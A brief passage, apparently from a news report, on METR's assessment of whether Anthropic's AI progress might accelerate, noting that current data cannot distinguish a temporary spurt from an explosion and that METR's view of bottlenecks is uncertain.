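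Today's data also cannot show where an acceleration would end, since a temporary growth spurt looks like an explosion at first. METR found no sign that algorithms, compute or data would hold back Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view.
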